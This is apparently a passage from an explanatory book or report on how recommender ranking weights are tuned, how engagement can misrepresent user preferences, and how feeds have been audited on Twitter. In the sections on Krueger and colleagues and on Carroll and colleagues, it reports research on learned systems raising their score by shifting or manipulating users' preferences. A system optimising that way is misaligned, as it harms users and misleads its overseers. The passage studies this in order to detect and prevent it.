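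By 2025 the method was standard. *Experimenting, Fast and Slow* (Feng, Daulton and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta, Google, Lyft, LinkedIn and Pinterest among its users, and reports that Meta's version has led to more than 30 major launches a year across the company. In one experiment, the setting that looked best on the first day was no longer the best a week later, so the paper proposes running one long test alongside a series of short ones and using the long test to correct the short ones. This catches effects that take about two weeks to appear, but not effects like those Facebook took two years to see after it removed quality terms from its ranking.

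### How a guardrail picks the winner

People still make several decisions when a tuner sets the weights. In an invented example, a platform keeps the weight on a like at 0.5 and chooses three weights to test for a reply. It chooses return visits as its target metric and sets two guardrails: no more than 12 complaints per 10,000 visits, and at least 60% of surveyed users satisfied.

| Reply weight | Change in return visits | Complaints per 10,000 visits | Satisfied users |
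|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5% | 8 | 70% |
| 2 | +2.0% | 11 | 64% |
| 4 | +3.0% | 14 | 61% |

A weight of 4 brings the most return visits but too many complaints, so the tuner picks 2. It would pick 1 if the platform lowered the complaints limit to 10, and 4 if the platform raised the limit to 15.

In the earlier example, the parking post ranked above the holiday photograph once a reply was worth more than 1.5. Lowering the complaints limit from 12 to 10 therefore puts the photograph back on top, although nobody has discussed whether a reply is worth more than three likes. Making survey satisfaction the target would also put the photograph first under any of the three limits. People now make the value judgement when they choose the target metric and guardrails, rather than when they set the weight.

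The table also shows that the stricter limit reduces return visits by 1.5 percentage points and avoids three complaints per 10,000 visits. An auditor would need the whole table, not just the winning weight, to ask whether that trade-off was fair.

The tuner can only account for what is in the table. If the platform doesn't measure how often replies are insults, the tuner can't reject a setting for encouraging them. Feng and colleagues report that first-time users of Meta's system often forget to specify all the limits they need. For instance, an engineer who maximises the quality of uploaded videos may find that many uploads fail because every video is sent at high quality, even over poor connections. They also say that decision-makers often weigh many trade-offs before a launch and find it hard to turn them into an objective.

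One answer is to ask for comparisons instead of a formula. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, alternate between testing settings and asking a decision-maker which of two sets of results is better. A manager might choose between the first two rows of the table, and the algorithm would estimate the manager's priorities from a series of such choices. The value judgement then lies in the manager's answers, and another manager might answer differently. Other researchers infer what each user action is worth from a signal they trust more, such as a survey answer.

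### YouTube's Learned Ranking Function

YouTube also used to rank videos with a fixed formula, using Bayesian optimisation to search for the best multipliers. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the replacement, a system that trains a small neural network to predict what will follow if a viewer clicks on a video. YouTube introduced it first for the recommendations beside a playing video, then on the homepage and in Shorts, its short-video feed.

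The system treats a viewer as going down a list one video at a time. At each video the viewer clicks, leaves the list or looks at the next one. The score for a video is

score = p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave)) × lift

Lift is the predicted future reward if the viewer clicks on this video, minus the predicted future reward if the viewer leaves without clicking. The second figure isn't zero, because someone who leaves the list may come back through the homepage or a search.

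Suppose two videos each have a click probability of 0.10. The first has a leaving probability of 0.10 and a lift of 4, so it scores 0.5 × 4 = 2. The second has a leaving probability of 0.30 and a lift of 6, so it scores 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. The second ranks lower because it drives away more viewers who would have gone on to something else. Wu and colleagues prove that ordering videos by this score gives the highest expected reward if viewers behave this way.

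YouTube has secondary objectives too. To include them, the system replaces the single lift with a weighted sum:

lift₁ + w₂ × lift₂ + w₃ × lift₃ + …

The first term in the score is for the main objective, and the others are for secondary ones. The weights were fixed at first, but whenever engineers changed the model, the balance between objectives shifted, and they often had to search for new weights. So they had the system update the weights during training. On a small share of lists, the system moves a random video to the top and records what viewers do. It then searches for the weights that minimise the secondary terms' effect on the scores while keeping the combined lift well enough correlated with each secondary reward.

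The first version of the system beat the old formula by 0.21% on YouTube's main satisfaction metric, and adding the click-and-leave ratio raised the metric by a further 0.66%. Letting the weights adjust had a larger effect. The same change to the model moved a secondary metric by 13.15% with fixed weights, but by only 1.46% with adjustable weights.

Another test shows why an auditor needs to know where the company measures the result. When the researchers gave no value to viewers who left a list, rewards from that list rose by 0.2% but the metric for YouTube as a whole fell by 0.46%, so an audit of the list alone would have recorded an improvement.

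The main objective is "user satisfaction on watches". Wu and colleagues compare it to a metric in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a Google study of a large unnamed platform. That metric combines engagement with a model's prediction of how each user would have rated each item in a survey. Only about 2% of surveys got a response, so the metric relies almost entirely on predicted answers. Most of the ratings users did give were high, perhaps because people prefer to answer about things they enjoyed.

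There is some evidence that the predictions are useful. When Christakopoulou and colleagues trained part of the recommender on predicted satisfaction as well as engagement, actual five-star answers rose by 0.48% and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Dislikes also fell, although the researchers hadn't included them in the reward. But the reward still depended on the researchers' judgement, because they chose to give no credit for engagement with an item unless the predicted probability of satisfaction was above 0.75.

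### The smallest weights that meet the guardrails

A year later, YouTube researchers published a method devoted to guardrails. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe Automated Constraint Targeting, which starts from the score for the main objective and adds only as much weight on other objectives as the guardrails require:

minimise w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ², subject to Sᵢ(w) ≥ εᵢ for every i

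Sᵢ(w) is the level of secondary metric i under the weights w, and εᵢ is the guardrail for that metric.

To estimate each Sᵢ without a new live test, YouTube shows pairs of randomly chosen videos in prominent positions on a small share of requests and records viewers' responses, such as likes. For any candidate weights, the algorithm works out which video in each pair would rank higher and averages the likes on the higher-ranked videos. Across 100 past experiments, these estimates correlated at 0.82 with the actual change in one metric.

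Suppose the algorithm tries weights of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on likes, and the number of likes meets its guardrail at 2 and at 3. The algorithm picks 2. If engineers install a new model the next day and likes now meet the guardrail at a weight of 0, it picks 0. An outsider who saw the weight fall from 2 to 0 might conclude that YouTube had stopped caring about likes, even though its standard had not changed. By contrast, Facebook cut the weight on angry reactions because it had made a decision about anger.

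YouTube repeats the calculation regularly, for instance every day. It also calculates a separate formula for each experiment in progress, so many can be in use at once. In a live test, the researchers used a version of the model that they knew would lower one secondary metric. With a weight set by hand, the metric fell by 13.4%. With Automated Constraint Targeting, it fell by 2.25%, which is more than the 0.8% or so that routine retraining causes.

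Choosing the smallest weights assumes that a secondary objective matters only up to its guardrail. Once a metric has reached that level, the method gives no credit for raising it further, even if doing so would barely reduce the primary objective. This may be reasonable for a minimum share of new creators, but it is harder to defend for the accuracy of health videos. Chang and colleagues don't say enough about what their guardrails protect for readers to judge whether the assumption is reasonable there. They describe one of the two metrics they tested only as "a video property" and the other as governing how different formats rank, and they don't publish the guardrail levels.

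### New weights for every request at Pinterest

YouTube's recalculated formulas still apply to everyone in the same experiment. In *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) describe a system for Pinterest's home feed that instead picks new weights each time a user requests the feed.

The previous formula had fixed weights of 91.6 for saving a Pin and 9.1 for viewing Pins that the site presents as related to another Pin. These two terms made up almost 90% of a typical score. The new system chooses each of these two weights from seven possible values, which gives 49 pairs, and does not change the other weights.

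It makes the choice by reinforcement learning, a technique in which a program learns from recorded rewards which action works best in which situation. Pinterest first used random pairs of weights on up to 1.25% of requests. From 14 days of these records, a neural network learned to estimate two probabilities for each pair, given the user's profile, recent activity and circumstances. Q(save) is the probability that the user will save at least one Pin, and Q(related) is the probability of at least one related-Pin view. The system then uses the pair of weights with the highest value of

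α × Q(related) + (1 − α) × Q(save)

People choose α, a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much saves count relative to related-Pin views, even though there is no single set of weights to inspect. At α = 0.24, a request that leads to a save counts as much as about 3.2 requests that lead to a related-Pin view (0.76 / 0.24). At α = 0.17, it counts as much as about 4.9.

The researchers estimated the effects of 25 values of α from another week of records and discarded any value that another value matched or beat on both measures. They call the remaining values a "governance artifact", because decision-makers can see the trade-offs and switch between them without retraining anything. They then tested three values for two weeks, each on 1% of home feed traffic. The table gives the changes from the old weights.

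| Measure | α = 0.17 | α = 0.21 | α = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves | +2.26% | +1.35% | +0.66% |
| Related-Pin views | −0.21% | −0.04% | +0.30% |
| Successful sessions | −0.09% | −0.02% | +0.13% |

A successful session is one with at least one important positive action. The value of α that produced the most saves did worst on successful sessions. When the researchers chose α separately for each group of users, one group of casual users saved 7.62% more, but their successful sessions hardly changed.

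The researchers also tested a fixed pair of weights, equal to the average of those the system had been choosing, to find out whether personal weights mattered. Saves fell by 0.24% with the fixed pair and rose by 0.12% with personal weights. An auditor who knew only the average weights would therefore have got the direction of the effect on saves wrong.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the system considers only the current request, so it can't account for whether people come back. It also treats a request that leads to two saves the same as one that leads to 200.

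### Harder to trace, easier to state

An auditor could look for the memo that explained a number in Facebook's points system. When Bayesian optimisation chooses a weight, the explanation is that the weight did best among the settings tested within the limits. That is a real reason, but it doesn't include a judgement about what a reply is worth.

An auditor also cannot always judge one weight at a time. In *Uncertain Multi-Objective Recommendation via Orthogonal Meta-Learning Enhanced Bayesian Optimization*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained recommenders on video game data, giving different weights to objectives such as diversity and fairness. When one weight was 0.1, raising another from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the accuracy score from 0.075 to 0.067. When the first weight was 1.0, the same increase raised accuracy from 0.070 to 0.072. The differences are small and some may be noise, but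 they illustrate how the effect of one weight can depend on the others.

If a platform recalculates its weights every day, a published list is soon out of date, and an auditor needs a log of past weights to explain what someone saw last month. If the weights are personal, the log has to cover each request and show whether weights differ between groups. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Pinterest advertising system that uses age, gender and location among its inputs when it picks weights. The weights could therefore differ between men and women even if nobody intended it.

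The same work also contains the best reply to these worries, which is that an algorithm can't set the weights until the company writes down its target, and the company can then test other targets against it. Pinterest previously had a leadership team drawn from several departments set the weights for advertisements. Yang and colleagues call this kind of tuning "often unprincipled", because the people doing it often had no clear mathematical statement of what they were trying to achieve.

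Pinterest did this with three versions of the reward. The main version combined expected revenue with credit for predicted clicks, clicks lasting over 30 seconds, and conversions such as purchases. It raised the click rate by 9.71% without a statistically significant change in revenue. A version that counted only revenue raised revenue by 0.23% but lowered long clicks by 3.81% and conversions by 6.29%. A third version, which gave the same credit for clicks in every type of campaign, raised the click rate by 11% and cut revenue by 1.29%. A manager can see the trade-offs of each choice from these results, which is much harder to do from an argument over whether a weight should be 5 or 1.5.

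Staff also set the numbers inside the reward by hand. In campaigns meant to attract clicks, they gave a click a coefficient of 1.0 and a long click 0.5, under the heading "Estimated User Value". This treats a click on an advertisement as a benefit to the user, which someone still has to justify. In 2026, some companies began to let language-model agents edit the reward, so the agents now make some of these value judgements.

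The reply is convincing for an auditor inside the company, if the company has kept the target, the limits, the rejected options and the names of those who approved them. A tuner produces much of that record automatically. Outsiders gain far less, since YouTube does not identify most of its secondary objectives in its papers. A clear target can also be a bad one. If Facebook had used Bayesian optimisation to maximise its 2018 points, everyone involved would have known the target, but the tuner would have searched for the weights that produced the most 30-point comments, even if some of those comments were insults.

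## Models of why behaviour misstates preferences, 2020–2024

Tuning a recommender requires a number to maximise, and on most platforms that number comes largely from what users do. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers worked out mathematically when relying on such a number will lead a company to misjudge what its users want, even if it only wants them to be happy. This can happen because people sometimes do things they don't want to do, because the same action can mean different things, or because a ranking can change what people want.

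### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love crisps, or may hope the host will take it away. A host who refills the bowl because it is empty has mistaken behaviour for preference. If the bowl held salad, it would probably be safe to infer that the guest wants more.

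Their model gives each user two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and the researchers treat its preferences as the user's real ones. The user goes through a feed one item at a time, and four numbers describe the session:

- **v̄, the value**, is the average benefit of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- **q, the span**, is the probability after each item that system 2 is still interested. Once its interest ends, further items are worth nothing to it.
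- **p, the moreishness**, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. If it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to stop.
- **W** is what the user could have gained by spending the time for one item on something else.

At first, system 2 wants to be there. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, which averages 1/(1 − q) items. Each is worth v̄ − W. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. This adds p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W and gives nothing back. In total,

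engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the second line is negative, system 2 foresees this and the user never opens the app, so both figures are zero.

The term p/(1 − p) raises engagement and lowers value. When only p rises, each extra item adds one to engagement and lowers the user's value by W. The table shows this for v̄ = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Items per session | Value to the user |
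|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Slightly moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Very moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| At the limit | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Past the limit | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Two feeds can both produce sessions of five items even if one is worth ten times as much to the user. A company that sees only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed harder to stop using, engagement rises until the user gets nothing from the visit, and then the user quits. A charity with no profit motive would make the same mistake if it built a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed and knew only what people clicked.

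Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that is hard to put down may also be better. If v̄ = 3 + 2p, the value to the user climbs from 4 at p = 0 to 5 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.88, where a session lasts about 9.5 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the value to the user only at lower values of p.

Engagement can also mislead when nobody is impulsive. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, then it is either more moreish than the best content or has a longer span and a lower value. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. With p = 0, content with v̄ = 1.5 and q = 0.8 keeps a user for five items and is worth 2.5, while the starting feed in the table keeps them for two items and is worth 4.

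The model suggests several tests for an auditor with access to a platform's data. The auditor could ask users how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. Satisfaction keeps rising with session length on the feed that holds interest for longer, but eventually falls on the very moreish feed. The auditor could also ask people how long they had meant to stay, since the gap between intended and actual use estimates p/(1 − p). Prompting users to take a break can also help, because those who are still interested will carry on, while many who stay only because of system 1 will leave.

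These proofs assume an idealised user who knows what a visit is worth on average and sees items drawn independently from the same pool. They show that the divergence can happen, but not how often it does. Later research on X measured it by asking users about the posts in their feeds, and by separating fast engagement from slow in the site's ranking formula. More behavioural data won't necessarily help, because high-volume signals mostly capture quick reactions, as *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) gives a more hopeful result. In its model, a platform that shows several items at once can recover most of the lost value without measuring it, by putting risky but potentially very rewarding items beside popular ones.

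Users may also be able to correct the feed themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users whose deliberate system 2 decides whether to open an item and whose impulsive system 1 decides how long to stay. Suppose a tempting video holds a user for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for four. An algorithm that maximises viewing time will recommend the tempting video unless the user opens it less than 40% of the time. Each refusal gives up a little enjoyment now for a better feed later, so refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Shirali proves that there is a critical horizon, and that the algorithm steers users who look less far ahead than this. A button that takes a small effort to press and is useful only as a signal makes the necessary horizon much shorter, because it lets users register dislike without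 leaving.

### Anchoring value to one trusted action

Twitter users could click "See less often" on a notification about a tweet, and Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used these clicks to infer what every other action indicated about value. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each notification, much as psychologists treat intelligence as something that tests can measure only indirectly. The clicks served as their anchor, a rare action whose meaning is assumed. They assumed that nobody clicks "See less often" on a notification they value.

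If that is true, all such clicks fall on unvalued notifications, and it follows that

P(valued | action) = 1 − P(anchor | action) / P(anchor | action, not valued)

Suppose users press the button on 4% of the notifications they don't value, regardless of what else they do with them. If they press it on 0.4% of the notifications they retweet, the probability that they value a retweeted notification is 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.9. If they press it on 3% of those they open, the probability that they value an opened notification is only 1 − 3/4 = 0.25, so opening looks like a sign of dislike. But people often have to open something to find out that they dislike it. If they press the button on 10% of the unvalued notifications they have opened, the probability for opened notifications becomes 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

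The researchers ran into this problem on Twitter. Their first full model left out the link between opening a notification and pressing the button. It estimated a 0.32 probability that a user valued a notification they had clicked, below the 0.5 the researchers had assumed before seeing any behaviour, so a click counted against a notification. When they added the link, the estimate rose to 0.65 for a click and from 0.57 to 0.93 for a reply.

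No one can observe the bottom half of the fraction, so it has to come from assumptions. Milli and colleagues need three about the anchor:

1. The anchor carries information about value, whatever else the user has done.
2. Pressing it does not affect the user's other actions, which is plausible because it usually comes last.
3. Once a user has pressed it, knowing which actions led up to it reveals nothing more about value.

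The researchers prove that these assumptions give a unique answer if the map of which actions depend on which is correct and the modeller supplies a few more numbers. The hardest to supply are how often people open notifications they value and how often they open ones they don't. The researchers estimated these rates by comparing notifications Twitter had sent at random with others its algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call the method a rough heuristic. For instance, if Twitter had trained the algorithm to attract clicks, the chosen notifications would get more clicks for reasons unrelated to value.

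The finished model draws distinctions that a simple weighted sum cannot. A long time in the app is strong evidence of value if the user came in through the notification (0.91), but not if they were already in the app when they clicked on it (0.64). Milli and colleagues judged the model by whether its inferences looked sensible, for example whether a retweet counted for more than a click. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had already changed an earlier version whose inferences didn't look sensible. They recommend further checks, such as whether the measure predicts survey answers and whether more people complain or leave once the platform uses it.

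A biased anchor distorts how the model interprets every other action. Readers might linger over news of a war they care about, then press the button because they have had enough for one day. The model would treat each press as proof that the news was worthless, and would count lingering as a weaker sign of value in every notification it scored. A positive anchor has the same weakness. The researchers decided against using Twitter's "favorite" button because people also pressed it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) makes a similar assumption about questionnaires, treating them as a direct reflection of a user's true satisfaction.

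The choice of anchor also determines what "value" means. If the anchor is "See less often", value means something close to not being annoying, whereas a question about time well spent would define it differently. An auditor would therefore look for the value judgement in the anchor rather than in the table of weights.

YouTube now uses a related method for Shorts. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that first predicts behaviour from the video's length, the user's habits and the circumstances of the session. It attributes the remaining behaviour to three hidden quantities: how much the user consumes, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. The model uses surveys and negative feedback to set the direction of the third quantity. The ranking score leaves out active response, because a strong reaction isn't evidence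 of preference unless we know whether it is positive or negative. In a live test the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. The score still includes consumption, so it may give some credit to videos that viewers regret watching.

### Systems that change what they measure

The models so far take the user's preferences as fixed. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its audience easier to predict, either by changing people's interests or by driving some of them away. They call the incentive to change the audience "hidden" if the system's training gives it no means of discovering that strategy, even though it would raise the score.

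One of their tests is a game in which a program can give up half a point now to make its next score one point higher. A program trained to maximise only its current score should not make this trade, and with ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. Copies that had made the trade earlier now had higher scores, so they were kept and copied. Large groups of copies often ended up making the trade, although nobody had changed the scoring rule.

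The same thing happened with a simulated news recommender. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less. Over 20 trials, the outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed the readers' interests faster and further. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, those with the outer loop changed their audience more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. Moving the copies between separate groups of users, so that no copy could benefit from changes it had caused, worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

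The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so it shows how a training method can exploit them but not how strong they are in real readers. A tuner is also an outer loop, so it may carry the same risk, though the risk is probably smaller with Bayesian optimisation, which adjusts a few settings, than with the method Krueger and colleagues tested, which also copies everything the best programs have learned. An auditor who checks only that the target metric is unchanged could miss this kind of change.

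Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how much the evaluation of a recommender depends on which preferences are used to judge it. Their simulated users could drift towards tastes that were easier to satisfy, and users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them more profitable to serve. One recommender maximised immediate engagement and another long-term engagement. A third also looked to the long term, but the researchers rewarded it for choosing items that suited users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The table gives each recommender's average total score, where higher is better.

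| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term, with the added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those users held at each moment | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have developed under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Long-term engagement is the best objective by the first standard, which is the one engagement data provide, but the worst by either of the other two. Optimising for it had shifted users towards tastes that were easy to satisfy and then satisfied those tastes.

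A real platform can't observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from records of what users had seen and chosen. The model ranked the long-term recommenders correctly but overestimated the harmful one, scoring it 1.28 by users' starting preferences when the true score was −0.08. An auditor with only the estimate would have concluded that users had gained slightly by their original preferences. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how far recommenders manipulate preferences in practice.

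### Whose preferences count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-state example of a system changing a user's preferences. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate each one at −100, but seeing one turns him into a believer who rates each at +100. If a system shows him three, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 by the preferences he holds at each moment, −300 by those he began with, and +300 by those he ends up with. Collecting more data about Bob can't settle which total is right.

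The paper compares eight answers to the question of whose preferences a system should serve, and finds a fault in each.

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Changing the user can pay off, as it does with Bob |
| The user's at the end | The user's earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user's at the start | The system holds people to what they once wanted, even after they have good reason to change their minds |
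| Those the user would have had without the system | The system gets no credit for helping people to develop better preferences than they would have had anyway |
| The user's at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The user's now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to justify their choice |
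| All the sets a user could come to have, none of which may rate the result worse than no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

A system that optimises for someone's starting preferences can still change that person for the worse. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that optimises for his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one. Planning over a shorter period doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes the incentive for slow manipulation but also hides the long-term loss of users' trust that clickbait causes.

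The scores in Bob's case would be the same if the system had instead introduced him to a difficult kind of music that he came to love. Most people would welcome that change but object to the one in Bob's case, so their judgement depends on facts the scores leave out.

An audit that reports "user satisfaction" without a date implicitly chooses between users' earlier and current preferences. A reader may at first dislike quarrels about parking but look for them after six months of seeing them every day. If surveyed then, that reader would say they were content with the feed. To find out what has changed, an auditor would have to survey people before and after they used the feed, and compare them with people on a baseline feed, such as one that shows the newest posts first. The auditor would then have to report the result by both sets of preferences and say which set the verdict is based on.

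More recent proposals make the baseline adjustable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would limit how far a system may move someone's preferences, at each step and in total, from where a comparison policy would have left them. It accepts that the right comparison depends on culture and stage of life. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) penalises large departures from an uncontrolled baseline and acknowledges that the weights express the platform's normative choices. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) would have a recommender withhold a suggestion when it is uncertain whether the user would benefit. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows mathematically that users who know a feed is influencing them can limit the change in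 their opinions by consuming less of it.

### The case for trusting behaviour

A defender of revealed preference can grant that behaviour is imperfect evidence and still argue that the alternatives are worse. Few people answer surveys, and those who do are not typical. People can also claim tastes they would like to have, because an answer does not commit them to anything. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), for example, young American adults expressed their values by designing news feeds for imaginary people, which did not commit them to reading the feeds themselves. A choice, by contrast, takes time that the person could have spent on something else. Anyone who overrules people's choices in the name of their "real" preferences also has to decide what those are. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that they are the preferences of system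 2.

Their own model supports part of this defence, since longer sessions do mean happier users if p is zero and all content is about equally valuable. They also prove that small departures from those conditions do limited harm. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05, every item's value is within 0.1 of 3, and the best possible feed gives sessions of four items worth about 8 in total, then maximising engagement reduces that total by less than 1.

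The argument from what people give up to watch is weaker, because it assumes that they weighed the loss. A viewer whom system 1 carries on to the next video loses W without comparing it with anything. In the model, system 2 makes that comparison when it decides whether to open the app. If the value of people's alternatives is spread evenly from 0.5 to 2.5 per item, with v̄ = 3 and q = 0.5 as before, everyone visits when p is 0 and sees two items on average. When p is 0.75, only the 35% of people with alternatives worth 1.2 or less still visit, but they see an average of five items each. Total viewing therefore falls by an eighth, even though sessions more than double in length.

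So the company can detect the harm here from behaviour if it counts who comes back as well as how long they stay. But a visit shows only that someone expects to gain something, however little, and at p = 0.8 the user in the first table gains almost nothing. People also arrive without deliberately choosing to, for example through a video embedded on another site.

The complaint about surveys applies most strongly to using them to train a ranking, which takes a great deal of data. Checking whether satisfaction rises or falls with session length needs far fewer answers, but if the people who regret their sessions are the ones who ignore the survey, a moreish feed will look healthy. The anchor method avoids questionnaires by relying on an action, so it is a form of revealed preference that treats deliberate acts as better evidence than automatic ones. But effort alone doesn't make an act good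 evidence of what someone wants; a furious comment, for example, takes more effort than a like.

Behaviour is hardest to defend as evidence of preferences when the system has changed the preferences themselves. Suppose a recommender leads a user, Bob, to believe in conspiracy theories. He then chooses conspiracy content deliberately and gives up other things for it. His clicks and survey answers both reflect his new preferences accurately, but they can't show whether the system should have changed them.

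## Comparing feeds with what users say they want, 2021–2026

To measure how far engagement differs from what people want on a real platform, researchers need to know what a person would have seen without the ranking and what that person thinks of the difference. Since 2021, several audits of Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) have provided one or both.

Researchers usually collect each user's ranked feed and, at the same moment, a baseline feed, normally the newest posts from the accounts that user follows. They label the posts in both feeds, for example as angry or political, and compare them. Someone might see angry posts because they follow angry people or because the day's news is bad. Either cause would affect both feeds, so the remaining difference comes from the two ways of choosing posts.

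### Calculating amplification

Amplification is how much more exposure an item gets under the ranking than under the baseline feed:

amplification = (exposure in the ranked feed ÷ exposure in the baseline feed − 1) × 100%

Suppose 100 people let researchers record their baseline and ranked feeds. A complaint about parking appears in 12 of the baseline feeds and 18 of the ranked ones, so its amplification is 18/12 − 1, or 50%. A holiday photograph appears in 12 baseline feeds and 9 ranked ones, so its amplification is −25%. An amplification of zero means the ranking made no difference to how many people saw the post. Large percentages can describe small changes, since a post that goes from one viewer to three has an amplification of 200%.

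Exposure can also be counted in posts instead of people. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* starts from all the tweets by the accounts a user follows. If those accounts publish 200 tweets and the user's screen displays 20, the neutral rate is one in ten. If local campaigners wrote 50 of the 200, a neutral selection would include five of theirs. If the screen displays eight of them, the campaigners' amplification is 60%.

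### Twitter's own experiment

When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a newest-first timeline. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked timeline. Because Twitter had assigned users at random, the groups should otherwise have been alike. The researchers, most of whom worked at Twitter, counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

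"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" measured the reach of 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, Twitter's ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. It amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43% in Canada, and the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112% in the United Kingdom. Germany showed no significant difference. Contrary to the common belief that such rankings favour political extremes, far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country.

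But when the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no significant link with party. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two left-wing and two right-wing politicians each reach 10 people in the newest-first group and 20 in a ranked group of the same size, so each has an amplification of 100%. Nobody in the newest-first group sees more than one of them, so each party reaches 20 people there. If the ranking shows both left-wing politicians to the same 20 people, their party still reaches 20, and its amplification is 0%. If it shows the right-wing politicians to 40 different people, their party's amplification is 100%. An auditor who reports only one of these measures is choosing whether to assess fairness to individual politicians or to parties.

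The researchers also looked at links to US news articles, using bias ratings from AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. With the AllSides ratings, partisan sources gained more than centrist ones, and the partisan right gained slightly more than the partisan left. With the Ad Fontes ratings, amplification was unusually low for the partisan left, at 10.5%, and most of the other groups differed little. AllSides and Ad Fontes disagree most about left-leaning publications, so part of the finding depends on which ratings the auditor uses.

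Huszár and colleagues think their figures probably understate the ranking's effect, because people in the newest-first group still saw tweets that users of the ranked timeline had shared. They did not establish why the right gained more, and nobody asked users whether they wanted the extra political tweets.

### Asking users about each tweet

Outsiders can record what different timelines would have shown a Twitter user, although they can't assign users to those timelines. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and four co-authors did this with 806 American users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). A browser extension copied the first ten tweets of each participant's ranked timeline, covering the screen so that the participant couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts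 the participant followed. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both sets.

Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without being told which timeline each came from. For each one, they judged the author's emotions and their own, said whether the tweet was political, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other political side and whether the tweet had changed how they felt about each side.

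The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses, measures and analysis plan beforehand so that they could not pick the most striking outcomes afterwards. One hypothesis failed because the ranked tweets left readers angrier, sadder and more anxious as well as happier. The researchers had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall, on the assumption that pleasant feelings bring people back. They also departed from their plan by stopping at 1,730 pairs of timelines instead of 2,000, when money ran out, and by letting people take part up to four times.

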